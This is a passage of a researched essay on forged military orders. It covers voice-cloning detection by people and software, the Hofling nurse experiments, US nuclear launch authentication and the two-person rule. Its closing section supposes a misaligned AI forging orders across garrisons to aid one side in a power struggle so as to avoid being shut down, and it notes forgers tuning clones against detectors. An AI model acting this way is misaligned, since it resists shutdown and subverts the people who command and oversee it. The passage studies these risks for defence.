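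In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same" about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener said "same" only 11 per cent of the time for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just giving that answer to everything.

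In the second experiment, another 300 people heard single clips, half of them clones, and labelled each as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the genuine voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The first experiment is closer to the duty officer's situation, because when his brigade commander seems to be on the line, he is thinking about the order and not about whether a machine is speaking. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) also treats the two experiments' tasks as separate, and warns that a synthetic voice may now pass for a particular person, not just for a human being.

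Barrington and colleagues then played 25 new clips to 30 more people. Median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted speech, 77 per cent for spontaneous speech and 83 per cent for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The last group of clips also tended to be longer, and the experiment was too small to separate the effect of length from that of the type of speech. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep him talking. But in the first experiment, longer clips made listeners more likely to think they were hearing the same person. A long conversation may therefore help an officer who already has doubts, but it may also make an unsuspecting officer more likely to trust the caller.

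Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players caught 71 per cent of the fakes, compared with 73 per cent in a 2021 version of the game. However, the share of genuine recordings they accepted as real fell from 73 to 64 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. The two versions used different recordings of real people, which may explain some of the drop.

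Although the players' overall score on fakes was steady, they caught fewer of those made with newer software. They caught 61 per cent of the fakes from commercial services and 66 per cent of those from systems that work like VALL-E. Fakes from older designs were easier to spot and kept the average up. A forger would presumably choose one of the better systems.

If people really are becoming more suspicious, they will also doubt more genuine orders. A commander who phones to countermand a forged order needs his officers to believe him, but the players rejected more than a third of the real voices they heard. An officer who would rather not obey a genuine order can also claim he thought it was fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

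Other studies give lower figures. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* tested 54 native speakers of Spanish and Japanese, who were right 59 per cent of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, with the same scripts and "ums" for people and machines. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than listeners' general ability. The artificial voices were also stock voices, and clones may be harder to catch, since *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently leaned towards calling clones human.

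Training seems to help only a little. Müller and Choong gave players the right answer after each clip, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen, then levelled off. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Armies would do better to use duty officers' limited training time to practise callbacks.

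### Voices the listener knows

Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, while the duty officer has worked under his commander for two years. The evidence is mixed on whether this familiarity would help him recognise a cloned voice.

The most encouraging result comes from Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate the voices for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. People who knew the speaker rated the clone lower than the real recording or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clone. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and personal styles, which may appeal to strangers but not to people who know the speaker. This fits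 King's finding that current systems lose social traits such as accent. However, listeners may rate a voice as less trustworthy without realising that it is fake.

Another experiment used a clone of a university professor whom the listeners knew. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review it among 12 earlier studies and report that listeners recognised the clone correctly in only 37 per cent of cases. Listeners could also answer "no idea", so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result is still relevant to military orders, because a student who has attended a professor's lectures knows his voice roughly as well as a junior officer knows his brigade commander's.

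A speaker's fame may make a cloned voice harder to detect. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* describes preliminary work in which 120 listeners caught about 73 per cent of the clones of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited following, but only 63 per cent of those of Donald Trump. One listener decided that a speaker must really be Trump because he sounded like an idiot. The listener was judging the clip by whether it fitted his opinion of Trump, and a forger who knows a commander's habits could exploit similar reasoning. However, the comparison covered only two celebrities, so the gap could also come from differences in the quality of their clones.

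*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the closest match to the telephone call in the barracks. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent a voice for cloning and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the first person's number. The combination was highly persuasive, but seven calls are too few to estimate a success rate. Since the voice and the number were both familiar, it is unclear which was more persuasive. The participants saw no quick defence except agreeing on code words in advance.

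### Bad lines and live conversations

Nearly all these experiments used clean recordings, while orders often arrive over a poor telephone line or a noisy radio. A bad line could hide the small flaws that give a clone away, but it could also remove details that the software copies well, so the effect is hard to predict. In one study reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, researchers played the clips through a video-conferencing program, which compresses sound, and listeners were between 50 and 60 per cent accurate. All of them were blind or had poor sight, and another study of similar listeners without that compression got a similar result. Barrington and colleagues advise people to ignore background noise. Their listeners often cited it as a clue, but it made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

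A duty officer may be reading a map or listening to a second radio during the call. Gohsen and colleagues tested 30 people on clones of well-known newsreaders while they did a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones, and they did significantly better when they watched related news footage instead. But a light memory task is a poor substitute for the work of a headquarters in a crisis, and Gohsen and colleagues claim only that a low mental load does little harm.

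A conversation gives a listener more evidence than a clip does. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged dialogues involving 28 human participants and nine AI systems that listen and speak. None of the nine systems passed for human across 2,968 judgments. Those systems date from the start of 2026 at the latest, and newer ones are probably better. The judges also knew they were looking for machines.

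People who aren't expecting a machine may continue a call even if it sounds odd. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment with 240 people in which an AI system called ViKing telephoned participants without telling them that the caller was automated. ViKing persuaded many of them, including some who had been warned about telephone fraud, to give away sensitive information that the researchers had made up for the experiment.

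An impostor who speaks through a voice converter avoids the problem because he supplies the conversation himself. The security company NCC Group tried this on real organisations. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes*, the testers trained a model on a few hours of public audio, spoke to employees in the cloned voice and got them to disclose confidential information.

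### What an automatic detector measures

Software can detect traces of voice cloning that people miss. In a typical detector, one network turns short slices of a recording into numbers that describe the sound. A second network, trained on thousands of real and fake examples, combines the numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the voice as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speakers.

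Some detectors look for faint marks left by the component that turns a speech model's output into sound. Others measure how the voice resonates in the mouth and throat, which a speech model may not reproduce exactly. Neither method identifies the speaker. A human mimic, or a real colonel reading a forged order, would pass as genuine.

Detectors do much better than people on familiar material. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the players. But it was right only about 84 per cent of the time on fakes from systems like VALL-E, which are also among the hardest for people to detect.

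Detectors tend to do worst on voice models created after the detectors were trained. *DeePen* (2025) tested six detectors on two collections of speech, and some that were almost perfect on the older collection, from 2019, did far worse on the newer one. Adding background music or noise to the older recordings also lowered the accuracy of all six, usually by a lot. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) points out that developers train most detectors on English, which makes them less useful to officers who receive orders in other languages, such as Turkish or Korean.

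Telephones make the problem worse because, according to the same survey, detectors often rely on traces at frequencies above 8 kilohertz, which common phone and internet-call formats discard to save bandwidth. Lower frequencies survive better, but *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) found that telephone coding still removed between 13 and 51 per cent of the difference between real and fake speech in features related to the lowest resonance of the voice. Music formats such as MP3 removed only 1 to 10 per cent for most features. A detector that performs well on a podcast may therefore do much worse on a call. Mobile and internet calls also lose small pieces of sound in transit. Because both this loss and the speech format affect detectors, *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (2025) simulates five rates of loss and six speech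 formats.

If the army's detector is commercially available, a forger can test a cloned voice on it before the call and adjust the voice until it passes.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if an army used it on every call, because hardly any calls are forgeries. Suppose one call in 10,000 is forged, and the detector catches 95 per cent of forged calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. Out of a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly flag 9,999 genuine calls, which is about 105 false alarms for each forgery caught.

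Human suspicion is much less reliable than that. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study caught 61 per cent of clones and wrongly doubted 33 per cent of genuine voices. If officers made errors at the same rates on every call, they would raise about 5,400 false alarms for each true one.

False alarms add little work if each one leads only to a callback. A headquarters that receives 200 calls a day would make two extra callbacks. But people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong, and may then ignore a correct one.

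A flagged call is more likely to be forged if the army uses the detector only on calls that are suspicious for other reasons. Suppose that one in ten unexpected stand-down orders during a political crisis is forged. A flagged order then has a 91 per cent chance of being forged. But a noisy line could make the detector less accurate. If the detector caught only 70 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine calls, a flagged order would have a 44 per cent chance of being forged. One in 28 unflagged orders would also be forged, so the officer should call back whatever the detector shows.

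### Tests that are hard for a clone

The recipient can test the caller by asking them to do something that live cloning handles badly. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tried 20 such tasks, including whispering, speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth and talking over music. They recorded 100 people doing the tasks and made 1.6 million cloned versions.

Mittal and colleagues compared detectors by how often each gave a fake sample a more suspicious score than a real one, with both samples picked at random. A detector that guesses scores 50 per cent. Their detector scored 56 per cent on ordinary speech and 88.7 per cent with the tasks.

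The detector helped listeners. On a harder set of samples, they were right 72.6 per cent of the time on their own and 79.4 per cent when they could see the detector's result. When Mittal and colleagues used the detector's result for the cases in which listeners felt unsure, accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent. The detector alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. But when it was wrong, it led listeners into error in 29.8 per cent of cases.

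Unlike code tables, these tasks are likely to lose their value as cloning software improves. Mittal and colleagues used a newer voice converter than an earlier team had, and it made six of that team's nine tasks ineffective. Whispering also hides much of what makes a voice recognisable, so an impostor might switch off the software and whisper himself. Few duty officers would want to ask a brigadier to cup his hand over his mouth and repeat the order, so an army that wanted to use such tasks would have to make them routine, as it did with challenge and reply.

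A different approach measures the speaker's body as well as the voice. In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) attached three motion sensors to the straps of a tactical helmet, one under the chin and two beside the jaw. People's jaws differ in shape and in how they move during speech, and recordings of those movements are not readily available online. The work received funding from the US Army's research laboratory, and the researchers cite false battlefield orders as one reason for it.

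The researchers tested 43 students in conversation. Some sat, while others walked along a corridor and climbed stairs. For each person, they trained a model on one day and tested it on another. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system rejects the right person as often as it accepts the wrong one. Its median was 1 per cent or lower in every condition, and the chin sensor alone did about as well as all three sensors together. The researchers also tried to forge five users' movements from video of their faces. Every attempt failed, probably because video is too coarse to capture such small, quick movements.

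For 3 of the 32 people who sat, the error rate was far above the median, at more than 30 per cent. The system would be useless for a brigade commander with that error rate. It makes a new decision about every two and a half seconds, so even at a 1 per cent error rate, a genuine commander who talks for a minute has a 21 per cent chance of setting off at least one false warning if the errors are independent. Ineza and colleagues therefore want the system to warn the listener rather than cut off the call. The impostors in the test were also other students in the study, whose movements had probably helped to train the models, whereas a real enemy would be a stranger.

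A more basic difficulty is that the sensor readings have to travel to the listener along with the voice, and something has to prove that they come from the commander's helmet and not from a recording. A radio that can do this could also put a digital signature on the order itself, which would be simpler. The sensors would still help if an enemy had captured the commander's radio with its keys, because the enemy's jaw would not produce the commander's readings. They would not help if the enemy had also captured the commander and made him speak. The Turkish plotters wanted General Akar to read their declaration, and if he had given in, the readings from his chin would have been genuine.

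### The nurses and the unknown doctor

A caller may not need a familiar voice if people obey his title. In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on hospital nurses. A man telephoned a nurse on duty, gave the name of a doctor she did not know, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug, Astroten. He promised to sign for it later. The researchers had invented the drug and put harmless capsules in the medicine cabinet, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such a call, and the drug was not on the approved list, but 21 of the 22 nurses began to obey before an observer stopped them.

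Hofling's team also asked other nurses and nursing students what they would do in the same situation. Ten of the 12 nurses and all 21 students thought they would not give the drug. People are evidently poor at predicting their own obedience, so surveys about fraud may be unreliable. In one recent survey, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 Americans heard or read scam calls and said how they would respond. Overall, 16.5 per cent were willing to comply, and up to 36 per cent would or might do so if a relative seemed to be in trouble. The true rates could be higher. A summary of the study, SecureLogix's *The script matters more than the voice* (2026), reports that compliance depended on persuasive wording and not on how human the voice sounded.

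In 1977 the sociologists Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment in which only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The samples are small, but chance can't explain the difference between the two results. Allowing for sampling error, the rate of obedience was probably between 77 and almost 100 per cent in Hofling's study and between 1 and 35 per cent in the later one. Rank and Jacobson had changed several conditions, which the table compares with those of a forged stand-down order.

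| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | A forged stand-down order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supposed caller | A doctor the nurse did not know | A doctor on the hospital's staff | The officer's own commander |
| What the order required | Twice the maximum dose of an unknown drug | About three times the usual dose of Valium | Staying in barracks |
| Could the recipient see the harm? | Only from the label | Yes, from experience | Probably not |
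| Could she or he ask colleagues? | Hardly | Yes | Depends on the night |
| Result | 21 of 22 began to obey | 2 of 18 began to obey | No experiment |

The nurses in the second study knew the effects of too much Valium, so they could judge the order on its merits. They could also discuss it with other nurses. Because both conditions changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. The caller's use of a familiar doctor's name probably doesn't explain the drop in obedience, because nurses should have been more likely to obey a doctor they knew than a stranger.

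We can't infer from either study how many soldiers would obey a forged order. The nurses had no reason to think the caller was an impostor, and no familiar voice to compare with his. Hofling's nurses broke a rule by obeying, whereas a soldier would usually break one by refusing. Both experiments also used an order to do something dangerous, while a stand-down order looks harmless.

Colleagues are also less help in checking a stand-down order than in checking a drug dose. Any experienced nurse can tell another that 30 milligrams of Valium is too much, but the officers in a battalion headquarters can't tell one another whether brigade really ordered them to stay in. They can agree that the order is strange, which may be enough to make one of them phone brigade to check.

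## Nuclear launch orders: codes and the two-person rule

Orders to use nuclear weapons are probably the most heavily protected in the world. Unlike the nurses in Hofling's experiment, who acted on a telephone call, an American missile crew can't launch on one, however convincing the voice. The crew needs a coded message that matches codes in its own safe, and then a second crew or the crew of an aircraft has to agree. Much of the US system is secret, but official documents and former officers have described enough of it to trace an order from the president to the missile.

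### From the president to the missile

Only the president can order US forces to use nuclear weapons. An officer follows him everywhere with a briefcase nicknamed the football, which holds a list of prepared strikes and equipment for reaching the military's command centres. The president also has a plastic card of codes, known as the biscuit. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) points out that these codes only show that the person giving the order is the president, and are not launch codes, although people often call them that.

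The order normally goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. According to Live Science's *What are the nuclear codes?*, a senior officer reads out a challenge, which might be a few letters. The president finds the code on his card that starts with those letters and reads out the rest. This is much like the challenge and reply soldiers use on the radio, except hardly anyone else has such a card. The exchange protects the link between the president and the Pentagon, because an impostor with a perfect clone of the president's voice would still fail without the card.

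The command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles. The centre could send it within a minute. The launch crews never hear the president, so a clone of the president's voice can't help a forger at this stage either.

Each crew keeps a sealed authenticator, a card similar to the president's, in a locked safe and compares its codes with those in the message. This protects the link between the Pentagon and the crew, because an intruder who managed to transmit on the right network would also need the right codes. The unlock codes arrive with the order, so two officers who decided to start a war on their own would not have them.

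The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the final launch steps at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre now part of a historic site. Two officers each took a key from the safe, read the code aloud to each other and turned their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Today five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from any two are enough to launch, Knight-Boyle writes. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers. Land-based missiles could launch within two minutes of the order's arrival, and submarines would need about 15.

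A code can prove who sent a message without preventing an enemy from altering it. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security textbook, shows this with a simple scheme. A commander sends a three-digit number. An even number means "attack Russia" and an odd one means "attack China". The number is genuine only if it leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows the method but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But if he intercepts a genuine 012, he can add 337 and send 349, which leaves the same remainder but is odd, so the order changes from attacking Russia to attacking China.

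Giving each instruction its own secret remainder would fix this, because an enemy who saw one remainder would learn nothing about the other. Without a precaution like this, he could just as easily turn an order to launch into an order to stop. The real codes are secret and no doubt much stronger.

### Who is ordering, and whether he should

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran, was training to become a missile officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. When he appealed, it said the answer was beyond his "need to know", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He had to leave the Air Force after two years of appeals.

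If the codes match, the crew knows that the order came through the Pentagon from someone who passed as the president. The crew still doesn't know why he gave it or whether he was sober, so Hering could not have used any of the codes to answer his question. The Air Force doesn't want crews to judge these things for themselves, partly because an enemy might then doubt that they would retaliate. A code controller told the Department of Defense that for a crew with a real order, "it's just going to be automatic".

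Any judgement therefore has to be made before the message leaves the Pentagon. On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (Milley, 2021), a memorandum he gave Congress that September, explains that the procedures require a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order. The participants, who include the defence secretary, the chairman and a lawyer, also discuss whether the strike would be lawful and proportionate. Milley described himself as part of the chain of communication but not of the chain of command.

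The conference checks the president's identity and discusses his judgement, but only a failed identity check clearly blocks the order. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. It expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than refuse. The officer must still refuse an illegal order. But if enemy missiles were already on their way, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and some of his advisers might be unreachable.

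Officials have sometimes added checks of their own. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told commanders to clear any launch order with him or the secretary of state first. Milley likewise advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from Trump. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* notes that Milley had said publicly that he must be kept "in the loop", although he was not in the chain of command.

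Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow either instruction. An officer with a correctly coded order would have known that it came from the president, but not whether he was allowed to wait for Schlesinger. Informal checks like these are also not authenticated by codes, so an impostor who could imitate Schlesinger on the telephone might have caused the same delay.

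In April 2026, a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that the claim is uncorroborated and conflicts with established procedure.

### Should one person decide?

President Truman took control of nuclear weapons partly to keep them out of the hands of his generals, and in 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president decides on their use. Supporters of sole authority still argue that an elected civilian should control the weapons. They add that crews who might have minutes to act need to know whose order counts, and that a system that required several people to agree might fail to deter an enemy who could kill one of them first.

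In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain US commanders use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they could not reach him in time. For about a decade, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers thought this too dangerous, and he changed the orders in 1968. Under the old orders, a false report of the president's death during an attack could have done as much damage as a forged launch order. In 1944 the Berlin plotters had relied on a false report of Hitler's death.

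Opponents of sole authority worry about a president who is drunk, ill, misinformed or reckless. In a poll published in 2023, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with it. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Senator Ed Markey said the country should not rely on generals or protocols to protect it from a president who wanted a nuclear war. Kehler thinks a president ordering a strike out of the blue is about the least likely case. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a president can't start a nuclear war just because he feels like it. He and Kehler both count on officers to ask questions and refuse an illegal order. The political scientist Richard Betts and the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, consider a safeguard unreliable if it depends on soldiers disobeying without clear legal backing.

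The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. Even critics accept that the president has no time to consult Congress once missiles are in the air, but he usually has time before ordering a first strike, and bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use in particular. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks limits on a first strike are possible but doubts that the bills will advance. Requiring a second official to approve a first strike would add some of the judgement that codes can't provide. It would also give an enemy another person to delay or impersonate, so that official would need a card as well.

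### What a second person adds

The two-person rule applies far beyond the moment of launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is intended to prevent a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. In some areas, nobody may be alone. Both people must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong move promptly, so a guard who stands next to a technician without understanding the work does not count.

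The two-person rule works well against one malicious or confused person but is much weaker against a forged order. The arithmetic is the same as for the two approvers at Fideuram. If each officer would miss a forgery one time in five, two independent checks will miss it one time in 25, but two officers who rely on the same false evidence may still miss it one time in five. Real cases probably lie in between. If the officers judge half of all forgeries independently and reach the same verdict on the rest, the forger succeeds 12 per cent of the time, or about one time in eight.

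The second missile officer is there mainly to stop the first from launching without an order. That officer adds almost no protection against a forger who somehow has the right codes, because both officers sit in the same room, read the same message and compare it with the same card.

Adding more people does not necessarily help. In the textbook chapter's example, if one person makes an error one time in ten, five people will all make it only once in 100,000, but this holds only if their errors are independent. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. Handlers in the storage area, two sets of ground checks, a control centre and the aircraft's navigator should each have caught the mistake, but people skipped their checks, apparently because they trusted others to have done theirs. The warheads were missing for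 36 hours, and the aircraft stood unguarded for nine of them.

Before the US military tells the president that missiles are coming, it tries to confirm this with two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight that confuses a satellite shouldn't produce the same false missile on a radar screen. A battalion could test a suspicious order in a similar way by having one officer call brigade on a known number while another checks the code.

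However, people with the same evidence can reach different conclusions, so a second person can do more good by disagreeing about what the evidence means than by checking the same code again. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, though he had heard the same explosions as Savitsky.

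Secret sharing, which the mathematicians Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979, can enforce joint action without anyone watching, because no single person holds the code. Suppose the code is 1,234. The designer draws a straight line on a graph that starts at a height of 1,234 and rises by 50 with each step to the right. One officer receives the height after one step, 1,284, and the other receives the height after two steps, 1,334. Together they can draw the line and follow it back to 1,234. Either number alone is consistent with every possible starting height, so a thief who steals one learns nothing about the code. But if a forger convinces both officers that the order is real, they will combine their numbers.

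Britain relies less on orders sent at the time of launch. Its submarines carry the material for arming the missiles in safes under the officers' control, together with a letter from the prime minister about when to use it. An enemy can't forge that order during a war, because the prime minister wrote it beforehand, but could still try to convince the officers that the letter's conditions had been met.

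### Missing cards and a row of zeros

The best-known lapses involve the president's card. In 2010 General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under President Clinton, claimed that Clinton's card had been lost for several months in 2000. According to Live Science, nobody reported the loss until the codes were due for replacement, which then happened every four months. Knight-Boyle writes that a machine at the National Security Agency generates the code daily, so the practice may have changed since 2000, or one of the accounts may be wrong. If the codes already changed daily in 2000, it is hard to see how the loss could have stayed hidden for so long.

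A better-documented case dates from 1981, when a gunman shot President Reagan. Hospital staff removed his clothes with his code card still in them, and the FBI later recovered it. Knight-Boyle says the card had ended up in a hospital rubbish bin. A story that President Jimmy Carter sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit is only a rumour.

Someone who found a card could not launch anything with it alone. He would also have to reach the command centre on the president's equipment and deceive the people in the conference, many of whom know the president. A cloned voice might help him deceive them, but he would still have to explain why the president's aides were absent. The more likely danger is that the real president can't prove who he is. The vice-president has backup codes and could take over if the president were dead or incapacitated. If the president were well but had no card, there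 would probably be delay and confusion.

Another dispute concerns the codes that unlock the missiles. Former missile officer Bruce Blair (2015) said crews unlocked their Minuteman missiles with eight zeros until 1977, and that their checklists required them to make sure the panel showed only zeros. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair's evidence includes a 1973 manual that gives 00000000 as the normal switch setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering a different code.

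"Normally" might have meant only when the panel was not in use. But according to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, the command had to remove the code from the launch centres and put it in the launch message instead. Whatever the digits were, crews had evidently been able to unlock the missiles without outside help, so for years this safeguard against a rogue crew hardly existed. The command made the change so that one of the two officers could sleep during a shift. Blair says officers had been doing that all along, in breach of the two-person rule.

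### Orders to stop

Nearly all these codes and keys are meant to prevent a launch that the president has not ordered. The Air Force calls this nuclear surety. It also wants positive control, its term for the ability to launch when the president does order it, whatever stands in the way. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese explains that the voting system serves both aims. One crew can't launch alone, but several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

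The voting rule favours launching, because two of the five crews are enough. If each crew has a 10 per cent chance of failing to vote, independently of the others, fewer than two will vote only about once in 2,200 launch orders. A forger who wanted to prevent a launch would have to persuade at least four crews not to vote. If each had a one in five chance of believing him, independently of the others, he would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If the same message convinced either all of them or none, his chance would be one in five, and an airborne command post might still launch the missiles.

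That aircraft matters because crews can also lose contact with their missiles by accident. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported that a launch centre in Wyoming could not communicate with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes on 23 October 2010.

The Air Force protects a launch order against interference mostly with spare crews and spare routes. Much less is public about how a crew would recognise a genuine order to stop. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* requires the command system to ensure the authorised "termination" of nuclear operations as well as their start, but its account of how the president decides covers only the decision to use the weapons. Before launch, an order to stop could presumably use the same coded format as the order it cancels.

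The missiles have no mechanism for recalling or destroying them in flight, because an enemy might trigger it with a forged stand-down order. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who feared that people who knew about such a mechanism could use it to disable the missiles. He preferred having no stop order to having one an enemy might imitate. As a result, nobody can cancel a launch made in error.

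A forged order to take missiles off alert would also be hard to carry out unnoticed. *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that when President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert in 1991, maintenance crews needed up to two days to make them safe. That would give headquarters plenty of time to hear about an order it had never sent. A forged order for a battalion to stay in barracks would not involve this delay, because the troops could obey it without any maintenance work.

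A stop order also needs someone alive with the authority to give it. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became defence secretary, noted that the United States wanted to be able to end a nuclear war on favourable terms but also considered attacking the Soviet leadership. He asked who would then be left to help end the war. After such an attack, there might have been nobody with the authority to send Soviet crews a stop order, even if the codes worked perfectly.

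### Everyday orders

Orders to move troops or keep them in place rarely get anything like this protection. According to Milley's memorandum, ordinary communications between the president or defence secretary and the major commands pass through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs unless somebody directs otherwise. This gives a commander someone to call if he doubts an order, but no code to authenticate it. Further down the chain of command, as earlier cases showed, an officer may have only a voice or a name on a screen to go by.

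Requiring a sealed card and two officers is practical for launch orders because they have a fixed format and go to a small number of specially selected people, who train for them every month. A division might send hundreds of orders a day about fuel, roads and guard duty, and its staff would soon start skipping steps if each one required the same checks. Few of those orders could change the outcome of a coup, so an army could keep the strongest checks for stand-down orders in a crisis and for orders that change who is in command.

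A battalion could not simply copy the missile crews' practice of doing nothing when a message is invalid. Inaction is usually safe for a missile crew, but a battalion that does nothing may be giving the forger what he wants. A better rule would be for the battalion to keep following its last properly authenticated order until an equally well-authenticated one cancels it. If that order was to guard parliament, an unauthenticated telephone call could not send the troops back to barracks.

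The rule could also get people killed. If the last valid order was to attack, and the real commander can only telephone the battalion to warn that the target is full of civilians, his officers would have to ignore him. An army might therefore accept weaker proof for an order to hold fire than for an order to abandon a post, and require a callback within minutes for both.

### Newer equipment, newer weaknesses

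The United States is replacing much of the network that carries nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimated 250 or so separate systems, which are projected to cost $154 billion to maintain and modernise from 2025 to 2034. The work includes new satellites and a new airborne command centre for the president. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with industry about replacing the aircraft that can launch missiles if the underground crews cannot.

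Some of the equipment is safe from hackers because of its age. Officers told Wiese that the missile complex was mostly "off the grid" and that most modern computers could not connect to it. Knight-Boyle expects the network to become more vulnerable to cyberattack as newer systems replace the old equipment. Congress has ordered yearly assessments of how well the network would withstand a cyberattack. In its defence law for the 2025 budget year, Congress also stated that artificial intelligence should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the need for human action in carrying out a launch order.

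People have to give and carry out a launch order, but false information can still reach all of them. Dumbacher thinks the main risk AI poses to nuclear weapons is that inaccurate information could enter the intelligence or command system, and she warns that deepfakes in the news or on social media could distort leaders' perceptions in a crisis. A president who ordered a strike because he believed a fake would still read the right code from his own card, and every crew would find the message genuine.

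## How a misaligned AI might use forged orders

In all the earlier cases, people decided what the false message should achieve, even when software supplied the voice. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could forge orders to further those aims. For instance, it might help one side win a power struggle because the other side plans to shut it down. A duty officer who answers the telephone cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the goal, but mostly he does not need to, because the same checks apply. However, the AI could call many garrisons at once without accomplices who might expose the plot, though it would have nobody to send in person.

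### Who has proposed it

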